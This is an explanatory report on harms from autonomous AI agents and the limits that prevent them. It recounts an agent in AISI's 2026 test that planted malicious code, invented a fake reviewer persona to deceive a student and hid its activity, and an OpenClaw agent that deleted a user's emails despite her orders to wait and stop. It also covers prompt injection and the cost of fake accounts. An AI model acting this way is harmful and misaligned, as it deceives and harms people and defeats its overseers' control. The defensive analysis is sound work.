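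An agent could also use fabricated accounts to turn a platform's reporting tools against the target. Suppose a platform hides a page after ten accounts report it, until a moderator has checked the complaints. An agent with ten accounts could hide the potter's page alone, and report it again after each check. Any automatic threshold can be abused this way. Schroeder and colleagues see the same risk in one of their own proposals, a shared warning system that would collect feedback from users. Attackers could file false reports to blacklist legitimate opponents.

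### The Sybil problem

If a system counts each account as a person, one actor can pose as many people and get many votes. Reviews, polls, follower counts and complaint forms all count accounts. Computer scientists call this weakness the *Sybil problem*, after a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities.

Suppose the potter has 40 genuine reviews with an average of 4.8 stars. Twenty one-star reviews from fabricated accounts would lower the average to 3.5, and 100 would lower it to 2.1. A shop with 4,000 genuine reviews and the same average would still have 4.7 stars after 100 fake ones. People with a small following are therefore much easier to harm this way than large companies.

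One actor with 100 accounts can do nearly anything that 100 people with one account each could do. The system only has data on what accounts do, so a better formula for the average would not let it tell the two apart. It needs information from elsewhere, such as someone's assurance that each account belongs to a different person. Alternatively, each account can require enough money or effort that one actor can't create very many.

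Fabricated accounts are much older than language models, but a model makes them more convincing. Readers learn to ignore accounts that all repeat one sentence, and a person who runs a few believable accounts has to write everything they post. An agent can do that writing for many accounts. A cap of 1,000 model calls a day would limit 100 accounts to about ten replies each, but that is still plenty for an argument under a blog post.

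MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh under a single name. Readers would have found its claims harder to dismiss if several fabricated accounts posing as Matplotlib users had confirmed them.

### An invented reviewer

In July 2026, an agent invented a person to back up its own claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it compared seven models on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to complete a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents had access to the real internet so that they could download tools.

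An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came across an internet domain in the records of its test environment, then found the same domain in the email address of a real developer who publishes free software on GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's software would give it control of a machine in the simulated network. It opened a GitHub account under the name miraholt31 and proposed an update with hidden malicious code to a network scanner called myNetwork.

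Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed it. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his portfolio. *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters article carried by NDTV, reports that he posted a warning that the update contained "a hidden malware dropper", a program that installs other malicious software.

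The agent denied this through its first account. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, posing as an engineer in Germany who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It used the first account to thank the second for "the independent verification". The agent planned to post the second opinion a few minutes after its own reply so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of the model's reasoning in a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026).

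The trick partly worked. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it, and repeated his warning. The developer then rejected the update "for security reasons".

Accounts supporting the malicious update outnumbered those opposing it two to one. Demir won because he could run the code and see what it did. Someone defending the potter against accusations from invented customers would have no equivalent test, because claims about a person's character are much harder to check.

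The agent also wrote to two developers under invented names and sent malicious files to at least one of them. It left a fake automated notice for other AI agents, claiming that the update had been approved and only needed to be merged into the software. After Demir exposed the first account, the agent considered continuing under a new identity. It also tried to hide its activity and origin, and the resulting traffic set off AISI's security alert on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

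### What the other runs add

AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

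About one Mythos 5 run in five therefore included at least one such action. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would do the same elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. AISI also describes most of the 19 actions as parts of one sustained effort by a single agent.

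One agent controlled both Lena Brandt and miraholt31, which is an example of the Sybil problem. Some of the other accounts created the reverse problem because several agents used them in turn. Stopping an agent doesn't remove its account, and if the account becomes active again, the platform can't assume that the same agent has returned. An agent can also use an appeals process meant to protect people from unfair bans. SC Media reports that GitHub suspended one of the accounts during the tests and that the agent then appealed.

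AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where a suspicious outsider, apparently Demir, was testing its code. AISI thought that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. In its summary, AISI credits the developer with catching the malicious code. Reuters gives more of the credit to Demir, who had no duty to look and was there because he needed a job.

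### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the providers' *cyber classifiers*, filters that normally block the use of a model for cyberattacks. *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage* (Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare) quotes Anthropic's response that these conditions did not represent any of its production models. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. A reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog quoted a line from the agents' instructions that told them to try other methods and tools rather than give up if their first approach failed.

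AISI also mistakenly gave some agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one, which made the challenge look impossible unless they went outside the permitted scope. This gave those agents more reason to try something drastic. But agents with the right instructions also acted against real people or organisations in other runs, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

Experts disagreed about what to conclude from the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought that talk of AI "going rogue" hid the human decisions behind the incident, and she worried more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took the incident more seriously. Models from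 several companies had behaved in similar ways, although the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Schneier read the published instructions and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

Mitchell and Schneier are probably right that the instructions explain much of the behaviour, since deceiving people is a common part of hacking and the instructions didn't forbid it. But nobody told the agent to invent a colleague. It did so to get past one student's objection, and an owner who gives an agent a difficult but legitimate task may not think to forbid this either.

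It is also unclear whether the model knew that the people were real. Its reasoning sometimes suggested that it was acting in the real world and sometimes that it was still inside the exercise, and AISI has said only that the evidence so far is mixed. If the model took Demir for a test character, clearer instructions and better-separated tests might largely solve the problem, but if it knew that he was real, the same behaviour is more likely to appear in ordinary use.

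The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can invent a supporting witness and stick to the story under questioning, but weak evidence of how often deployed agents would do so. AISI said it planned to work with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review whose scope was still undecided. METR does not appear to have published it yet.

### What a hundred accounts cost

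Most platforms ask a new user to confirm a phone number, and sellers openly offer these confirmations, or *verifications*, to people who want fake accounts. Their price matters if a platform relies on cost to limit fabricated accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index records this price daily. The study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, appeared in Science in December 2025 and covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

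The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025. The last column shows each average multiplied by 100.

| Country or platform | One verification | 100 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $8 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $10 |
| United States | $0.26 | $26 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $324 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $493 |
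| Meta, all countries | $0.08 | $8 |
| X or Instagram, all countries | $0.10 | $10 |
| TikTok or LinkedIn, all countries | $0.11 | $11 |
| Telegram, all countries | $0.89 | $89 |
| WhatsApp, all countries | $1.02 | $102 |

A hundred verifications cost about 62 times as much in Japan as in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID requirements.

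A working account costs more than these figures, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, 100 working accounts at the American average would cost about $124 from the first seller and no more than $29 from the second. Platforms may also remove new accounts soon after they appear, and the buyer then has to replace them.

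High prices for fake accounts in one country don't necessarily protect the people who live there. An attacker can use a Facebook account registered in Russia to comment on a Japanese shop, and most readers won't notice where it was registered. On Telegram and WhatsApp, users can see which country a phone number belongs to, so an attacker who wants to pass as a local has to pay the local price. This probably explains why prices rose before national elections by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They infer that influence campaigns caused the extra demand, but they can't tell from prices alone who was buying.

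Cheap accounts cost less than the text an agent would post through them. If 100 accounts each posted ten comments a day, at 0.9 cents per comment (the same as a personalised email), generating the comments would cost about $9 a day, slightly more than buying the 100 accounts at the Russian price. Buying them at the Japanese price would cost the same as 55 days of comments.

Price is a better defence against large campaigns than against an attack on one person. Verifying a thousand accounts costs $80 at the average Russian price and $4,930 at the average Japanese price, which could put off many buyers. But the agent in AISI's test used only two accounts in its argument with Demir, and verifying two would cost less than $10 even in Japan. The agent also created the accounts itself, and none of the reports mentions a payment.

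Someone who only wants to inflate view or comment counts doesn't need an agent. According to an earlier study by one of the index's creators, about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. An agent is more useful when the fake accounts have to reply to people.

### From two accounts to thousands

Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to run thousands of such characters together. In the final version of their paper (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in Science in January, they define a malicious AI *swarm* as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions as they happen. A swarm also needs little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

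In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to run political accounts on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Human staff could write a limited number of posts and were slow to learn from the results. A swarm of AI-run accounts could try many versions of a message, repeat the ones that got a response, and take part in a community for months. It could also plant the same claim in groups that normally disagree, so that it seems to have support on all sides.

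Evidence already supports some of this. Language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. One state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. The Cambridge researchers cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. But none of these examples shows thousands of agents coordinating for months with little supervision, or changing public opinion by doing so.

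The Russian campaign is also weak support for the forecast. If its posts mostly reached the same small group of users, the main obstacle may have been limited reach rather than a shortage of text, and cheaper text would not fix that. Schroeder and colleagues reply in part that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, which is harder to measure than votes.

No detailed rebuttal of the paper seems to have been published so far, and the paper itself includes most of the reasons for caution. According to the paper, the harms depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money, and people may respond by relying more on sources they can verify. Platforms also have some reason to act, because they lose revenue if users leave. Jonas Kunst, a lead author, says in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) that "We're not predicting outcomes",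 but adds that coordinated AI clearly lowers the cost of influence.

A later paper with the same first author, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It found no clear evidence in October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. Small models on ordinary computers can make political posts cheaper to produce, but nobody has tested them in a coordinated campaign outside the laboratory. Schroeder and colleagues expect people and AI to work together first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and judgement while the models translate, vary the wording and keep the invented characters consistent.

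AISI's incident is consistent with this. The agent that argued with Demir met much of the definition of a swarm on a very small scale. It kept up two identities, adapted to his objections without human help, and used both GitHub and email. But it was mostly one agent with a few accounts, and it was trying to get one developer to accept one update. It is still unknown whether the same behaviour would stay coherent across thousands of accounts.

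The doubts about mass persuasion matter less when the target is one person. The Russian campaign had to influence millions of people, most of whom saw little of it, while a harasser needs to reach only one, who will probably see much of what arrives. At the lowest prices, twenty verifications cost $1.60. Schroeder and colleagues also describe harassment in which invented accounts adapt their abuse to the target's replies. They warn that a journalist or academic may have withdrawn from public life before anyone can tell the campaign from real criticism.

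Public scepticism would give such a target only limited help. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and another co-author, expects people to trust unknown voices on social media less, which could favour celebrities and make it harder for ordinary people to be heard. The potter's real customers are mostly unknown too, so if they defended her from accounts with few followers and little history, readers might well take them for more invented people.

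## Which limits on the agent would prevent these attacks?

An owner can prevent many of these attacks by setting limits that software outside the model enforces. The owner can also write a rule into the agent's instructions, and the agent will usually follow it. But the rule is only text in the model's input, so if it goes missing or the model doesn't follow it, the agent can still do whatever its permissions allow.

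### How an order to wait disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her order ended "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent had followed this routine for weeks in a small test inbox, but in her real inbox it began deleting emails without asking. She sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended every process there.

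By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Fortune (2026) reported that she lost her entire inbox.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a short summary. This is called *compaction*. Yue thinks that her large inbox triggered compaction and that the summary left out her order. This is plausible, but it is her own explanation. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but told another user that she might have missed something (Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

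Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her order, and it said that it did and that it had violated the order. This is poor evidence that the order was still in the model's input during the deletions, because her question had just repeated it. The agent also said it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory that it must get approval first. That rule is another instruction, like the order it violated, and OpenClaw agents can edit their own memory files.

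A narrower credential would have prevented the loss. A *credential* is a password or key that gives a program access to an account, and some permit reading mail but not deleting it. If the agent had used one of those, the mail service would have refused every deletion, regardless of what the summary left out. Yue's messages telling the agent to stop were also instructions, which the model could fail to follow. Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model.

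### Checking each action before it happens

Software can refuse an action when the model requests a tool. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a program that compares each request with a list of rules. In the paper's example, an agent is asked to summarise its owner's recent emails and post the summary to the owner's chat account. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The rules allow the agent to read 20 emails and send a chat message to that account. No rule allows it to send email, so the program blocks the request to forward the inbox, and the agent finishes its task.

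Few owners would write such rules for every task, so a language model drafts them from the owner's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A separate program uses logic to check whether each revision would permit anything new. Someone has to approve any revision that does, but revisions that only remove permissions take effect immediately. In one set of tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

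Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On a second collection, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the software approved every revision automatically, to imitate a careless owner. The logical check gives no protection when every revision is approved, so the low success rates depended on the model drafting sensible rules. When a careful person reviewed the AgentDojo rules, no attack succeeded.

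*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes two criticisms of *Progent*. The first is that its guarantees depend on the quality of the rules, which people often get wrong when they write them by hand. The second is that injected text might lead the model to loosen the rules. The approval step answers the second criticism if the person approving is careful.

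For denial of service, the more important gap is that these rules apply only to requests for tools. If a rule lets the agent run a program, one permitted request can start a script that contacts a website 864,000 times a day. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a similar system and acknowledges that it doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that writes code therefore also needs restrictions on its processes and network requests. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that these can cover activity that checks on tool requests may miss.

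### Isolation and resource caps

*Isolation* means running the agent in a separate environment, such as a virtual machine or container, where it can't reach the owner's other files and programs. Resource caps limit how much of the computer that environment can use. The operating system enforces these caps by blocking new processes, ending a program that takes too much memory, or rejecting a write to a full disk.

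Suppose the cap is 200 processes. The self-copying program described earlier, which doubles every tenth of a second, reaches the cap in under a second and then stops growing. At one megabyte each, the copies take up 200 MB instead of 32 GB. The script that starts a helper every 10 seconds and never closes it reaches the cap after 33 minutes. The agent's own work will probably fail at that point, but the owner can still use the computer and end the processes.

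An agent also needs a spending limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats a report that two research agents at one company kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition. All eight agent frameworks the paper compared already offered time limits and a maximum number of rounds, so owners often only need to set the basic caps available to them.

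Isolation mainly protects the agent's owner. The agent MJ Rathbun ran in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, but this did not protect Scott Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish on the internet.

### Network allowlists and services that relay requests

A network allowlist can protect strangers by limiting which addresses the agent can reach. In Claude Code, it is part of a *sandbox*, a boundary that the operating system enforces around shell commands and every process they start. According to Anthropic, a command in the sandbox can reach the internet only through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against the list before passing on the request. The list starts empty. When a command needs a new address, Claude Code normally prompts the owner, but a strict setting blocks the connection instead.

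If the allowlist contains only one website, the page-watching script can't flood any other site. It can still flood the site it is supposed to watch, so the agent also needs a rate limit.

The owner also has to check that the sandbox is running, because it is off by default. If one of its components is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox, but the owner can set it not to start in that case. The list doesn't apply to Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox software.

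Allowing only certain addresses limits which sites an agent can reach, but not what it does there. A coding agent often needs GitHub, but the agent that invented Lena Brandt used GitHub to open accounts and argue with a student. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad address can let data leak. In its documentation on choosing an environment, it adds that any outbound connection can leak data the agent can read.

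A proxy built for a specific service can set more precise limits. In the online version of Claude Code, a proxy checks what the agent sends to GitHub, for example that it changes only the branch of the code the owner chose. The same approach could let an agent download code without letting it open accounts or post comments.

An allowed service that fetches web pages or sends messages for its users can also pass traffic to a target that isn't on the list, as OpenAI's crawler could have done before the company fixed it. An owner should treat access to such a service as access to everything it can reach. The owner can leave the service off the list, or provide it only through a tool that checks each request's final destination and counts the requests sent there.

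In 2026, network limits also failed in some laboratory tests. AISI had its own incident after deliberately leaving internet access open. It then decided to require staff to justify giving an agent internet access, rather than granting it by default.

### Rate limits for sites and recipients

A rate limit works best in the proxy, where the script can't change it. Anthropic lets owners customise its proxy with rules for outgoing traffic, which could include a rate limit. A common method is a counter that gains one permit a second and loses one with each request. When none are left, requests wait or fail. The counter needs a maximum, because otherwise an agent that had been idle for an hour could send 3,600 requests at once. The example site, which builds 20 pages a second, would need three minutes to answer them.

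The software that holds the mail credential can limit how many messages the agent sends to each recipient. In Agenra, for example, an owner can allow an agent to send one report to a colleague, Alice, at her address in the company directory. The software removes this permission before it sends the email and doesn't restore it if sending fails. If the mail tool wrongly reports a failure, an agent stuck in a retry loop therefore can't email Alice all night. But if sending really does fail, Alice gets nothing until someone allows another attempt.

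Agenra keeps two counts, one for the limit the user sets and one for the limit the application sets. If the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the software refuses the second. A company that runs agents for its customers could use the application's limit to restrain the customers as well as their agents.

### Separate, narrow credentials

An agent should have its own credentials, with only the permissions its task needs. For Chris Boyd's news digest, a tool that could send only to his own address would have been enough. A separate account also lets the owner shut off the agent without losing access to their own mailbox, and lets recipients see that its messages came from an agent.

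The agent's scripts can use a credential without holding it, which prevents them from copying it. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real key, and its proxy inserts the real key only into requests to addresses the owner has chosen. The owner has to list the keys that need protection, because the sandbox otherwise lets commands read most files on the computer, including those that contain credentials.

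Hiding a key from an agent doesn't limit how often the agent can use it. Even if the mail key is hidden, the agent could still send 500 emails unless the key or the proxy limits how many it can send and to whom.

### Approval before publishing or opening an account

The software can hold actions that are hard to undo and fairly rare, such as publishing a post about someone or opening an account, until the owner approves them. Yue had also asked for approval, but only in an instruction to the agent. Enforced approval would have blocked the delete command until she pressed a button that the agent couldn't press.

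An approval should cover exactly what the owner saw. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) makes each approval valid once, for the exact bytes that will run. Agenra does the same for messages, so the agent must ask again if it changes a word. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a polite blog post and publish an accusation instead. Approvals should also expire, because a message may still be waiting in a queue after the recipient's address has changed or the owner has withdrawn permission (Zhou and Zhang).

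People stop reading permission prompts when there are too many. If an agent asks 200 times a day and the owner spends 10 seconds on each request, reviewing them takes 33 minutes, and most will be harmless. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls this approval fatigue and reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. In this example, that would leave 32 prompts and about five minutes of reading. The figure is Anthropic's measurement of its own product, and it doesn't measure whether people reviewed the remaining prompts more carefully or caught more mistakes.

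It therefore makes sense to use fixed limits for frequent actions and save approval for rare ones, since an owner can review one blog post a week but not ten web requests a second.

### Expiry dates, a list of jobs and a complete stop

Background jobs should end on a set date unless the owner renews them. An expiry date would have ended the two scripts that Ash left running for an outsider. The agent must not be able to renew its own jobs, because a faulty agent could keep renewing a faulty script.

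A list of background jobs helps the owner decide which ones to renew. It should show each job's purpose, who asked for it, which addresses it contacts and when it ends. The software that runs the jobs has to compile the list, because an agent's account can be misleading. Scripts also shouldn't be able to schedule themselves. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, blocks commands from changing the file that stores its scheduled tasks.

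Stopping an agent doesn't always stop the programs it started. Programs can start other programs, known as *child processes*, which can continue after the program that started them has ended. OpenClaw's Stop button leaves some of them running by design. A complete stop requires first turning off scheduled tasks and heartbeats, so that nothing starts again, and then ending every process the agent has started. This is easiest if the operating system has kept them all in one group that they can't leave. The owner also has to be able to trigger the stop from a phone.

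Zhou and Zhang note that when an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the second can continue after the first changes its plan. To stop all the work, the owner therefore also has to cancel the credentials that the first agent has used or passed on. One system in their survey lets a shared agent keep its access as long as any valid authorisation remains. This makes sense for everyday changes, but in an emergency the owner has to find and cancel every authorisation.

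The table shows how far each control would prevent the four harms. These are judgements based on how the controls work. The studies covered here tested injected attacks, dangerous commands and overspending, but none measured flooding or fabricated accounts.

| Control | Exhausted machine or budget | Flooded website | Message flooding | Fabricated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and resource caps | Prevents most cases | Limits duration at best | Limits duration at best | Little effect |
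| Network allowlist | Little effect | Protects sites not on the list | Blocks channels not on the list | Blocks platforms not on the list |
| Rate limits per site and recipient | Little effect | Prevents most cases with one agent | Prevents it with one agent | Little effect |
| Narrow credentials | Can limit spending | Little effect | Restricts who can receive messages | Little effect |
| Human approval | Impractical for each process | Impractical for each request | Works for a few messages | Works if the owner checks |
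| Expiry dates and job list | Limits duration | Limits duration | Limits duration | Little effect |
| Complete stop | Ends it | Ends it | Ends it | Ends posting, but the accounts remain |

### One policy in numbers

An owner could limit an agent to one request per second per website and five messages per day per recipient, block it from creating new accounts, and make every background job expire after 24 hours.

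The example site can build 20 pages a second and normally receives 8 requests a second. With the limit, the agent's page-watching script adds 1 request a second, so by the queue formula the mean response time rises from 0.083 to 0.091 seconds, which no visitor would notice. Without the limit, the script raised it to half a second. The script now makes 86,400 requests in a day instead of 864,000, and then stops unless the owner renews it.

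Someone who receives 40 genuine emails a day would get at most 45 and need up to 15 more seconds to sort them. Boyd and his wife could have received a combined total of at most ten messages a day. The long conversation between Ash and Flux would have slowed to ten messages a day.

The policy still has gaps. A limit of one request a second doesn't limit how much work each request causes. In the example, each page takes 0.05 seconds to build, and ordinary visitors keep the server busy for 0.4 seconds of every second. If the agent requested a search that took 0.6 seconds, one request a second would take up the remaining time. A limit per site also fails if many sites share a server. An agent that sent one request a second to each of twelve small sites on the same machine would add twelve requests a second to its load.

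The message limit protects each recipient from repeated messages but still allows spam, because the agent could write once to 500 bloggers or send one false accusation to everyone in the owner's address book. Limiting the agent to, for example, five new recipients a day unless the owner approves more would help.

The ban on new accounts is the hardest part to enforce. An agent with an unrestricted browser can fill in a registration form like any other, and software may not recognise what the form is for, so the ban is only an instruction. The proxy can make it an access control by letting the agent read most sites but not submit anything to them. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that intercepts a browser's requests, which is the right place for such a rule.

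### A hundred agents under the same policy

Limiting each agent separately doesn't cap the total load from many agents. Twelve agents that each send one request a second would use all the spare capacity of the example site. A hundred would raise the load to 108 requests a second, and the backlog would grow by 88 a second. After one minute, a new visitor would wait more than four minutes for a page. The same hundred agents could also send one person 500 emails a day without any agent exceeding its limit. Sorting those emails would take 25 minutes.

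The limit must therefore also cover the agents' combined traffic to each site and recipient. To keep the example site's response time at a tenth of a second, the hundred agents together could send only two requests a second, or one each every 50 seconds.

The simplest way to limit agents started by another agent is to make them share its allowance. Ye and Tan apply this rule to tokens, so the helpers' budgets can never add up to more than the budget of the agent that created them. In 50 trials with three agents, total use never exceeded the shared budget. One agent did use 56,000 tokens against its own limit of 40,000 before the software stopped it, because the software counted tokens only after each call. Requests to a website are easier to limit, since the proxy can count each one before passing it on.

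A shared counter also has to handle one request at a time. Otherwise two agents can use the same permit, as happened with a shared budget in Khan's tests. The guarantees for Agenra, and for another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, assume that requests arrive one after another. Software that serves many agents has to put their requests in sequence, which may slow the agents down.

Which agents a limit covers also depends on who does the counting. An owner can count across all their own agents by sending them through one proxy, and a hosting company can count across all its customers. Nobody on the agents' side can count across unconnected owners who use different hosting companies, unless those companies share their data.

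An owner who wants to harm someone can remove limits that only the owner controls. Organisations can partly prevent this by requiring Claude Code's sandbox for all their staff and locking some of its settings, and an application can impose a ceiling such as Agenra's. But if a person runs an open model on their own computer, with their own software, no one else can enforce limits there.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

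Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has to copy a public archive of 50,000 pages would need almost 14 hours at one request a second, but less than an hour and a half at ten. Some sites, such as Read the Docs, accept more requests than the policy allows. A limit of five messages a day could block the sixth message of an ordinary conversation, or a warning that the owner's server has failed.

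Three studies measured both the protection and some of the cost.

| Study | What it limited | Without the limit | With the limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Tool requests | 39.9% of attacks succeeded | 1.0% | About the same number of tasks completed |
| Jing | Privileged actions, such as commands | 98.3% of attacks succeeded | 7.7% | 11.1% false refusals |
| Ye and Tan | Tokens and rounds of revision | 34,606 tokens per task on average | 3,461 | Success fell from 60.0% to 52.9% |

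The attack figures come from different tests, so the table can't show which system is best. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, for their main results. Only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without added protection, so the rules had fewer successful attacks left to prevent, though they still reduced the rate to 0.5%.

Jing's false refusal rate of 11.1% would be a nuisance in longer tasks. If refusals are independent, only 31% of tasks that need ten legitimate actions would finish without a false refusal. In practice the software would probably refuse the same kinds of action repeatedly, so some tasks would run smoothly and others would nearly always fail. Jing also ran 66 of the attacks in a sandbox and found a similar overall success rate, 7.6%, but the two methods often gave different results for individual attacks. The average is therefore more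 reliable than the result for any one action.

Ye and Tan tested agents on 70 programming problems. Some agents had no token limit and up to six rounds of revision. The others worked under a contract that limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and they received regular updates on how much they had used. The agents with a contract solved 37 problems, and those without one solved 42. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few problems the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance. The agents with a contract also used far fewer tokens. Most of that reduction probably came from preventing a few extreme runs, because the variation between runs fell by a factor of 525. The agents received the updates and the caps together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the caps achieved alone.

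Very tight limits clearly hurt the agents' performance. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, and 26% of their attempts ran out of time. With 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, they solved 86%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with their fixed budget of 10 cents.

An owner can reduce these drawbacks by making narrow exceptions. Someone who wants to load-test their own server could lift the rate limit for that one address for an hour and leave it in place everywhere else. But small changes to permissions can have unexpected effects. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. If the owner widens the permission for B to cover either file, the agent can delete A twice, but after deleting A once it may no longer be able to delete B. Their software checks a proposed change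 for lost abilities before it takes effect. In a test with 51 changes, it approved all 21 that kept every existing task working and none of the 30 that broke one. It doesn't check whether the new permissions are safe, so it would approve a change that let the agent send Alice two emails instead of one.

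## What can websites, platforms and targets do to protect themselves?

Websites, platforms and targets can't rely on an agent's owner to set limits, so they need defences that work whoever runs the agent. A website receives every request sent to it, and a messaging platform handles every message its users send to one person. Unlike an agent's owner, they can therefore cap the total, even when the senders have no connection to each other.

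### Reducing the work a flood can cause

Caching is usually the best first step because it doesn't depend on recognising bots. The example site from earlier can build 20 pages a second and normally receives 8 requests a second, so three page-watching scripts that together add 30 requests a second overwhelm it. But if the scripts all request the same page, and the site reuses each finished copy for ten seconds, it builds that page once for every 300 of their requests. The mean response time then rises only from 0.083 to 0.084 seconds.

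A cache can't help with a search that nobody has made before. The site can instead cap the number of searches that run at once, so that a flood slows down the search function but leaves the other pages working.

A site can also set a rate limit for each internet address. A limit of 60 requests a minute would block nine-tenths of the requests from a script that makes ten a second. The standard refusal can include a time to try again, and a well-written program will wait until then. But many people can share one address. If 30 students on a classroom's shared address each open three pages within a minute, they make 90 requests, and the site refuses a third of them. One agent's requests may also arrive from several addresses, so pages that take a lot of computing to produce also need a limit on total requests from all addresses.

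A content delivery network can absorb much larger floods than a site's own server can, as long as the server accepts traffic only from the network. But one company then decides who can reach the site, and its mistakes can block a reader from many sites at once.

### Proof-of-work gates

Some small sites make a visitor's computer do a little work before showing a page. Anubis, a free program that does this, sends the browser a random piece of text. The browser combines the text with a number and runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function whose output looks random. It tries new numbers until the output begins with enough zeros. If the site requires four zeros, one try in 65,536 succeeds on average, because each digit has 16 possible values. A browser that makes 131,000 tries a second needs about half a second, while the server checks the answer by running the function once.

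A reader will hardly notice half a second of processor time per request, but 100,000 requests would take a sender 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the notice that Anubis shows visitors, states that one person can ignore the extra load, but that it makes large-scale scraping much more expensive.

If renting a processor core costs five cents an hour, the job's fourteen hours of processor time cost only 70 cents. The gate limits an agent's speed more than it raises its costs. One core can pass the gate only twice a second, so the page-watching script would need five cores to keep up its ten checks a second. An agent with four cores could add eight requests a second to the example site, which would then take a quarter of a second to respond, but an agent with eight cores could still overwhelm the site.

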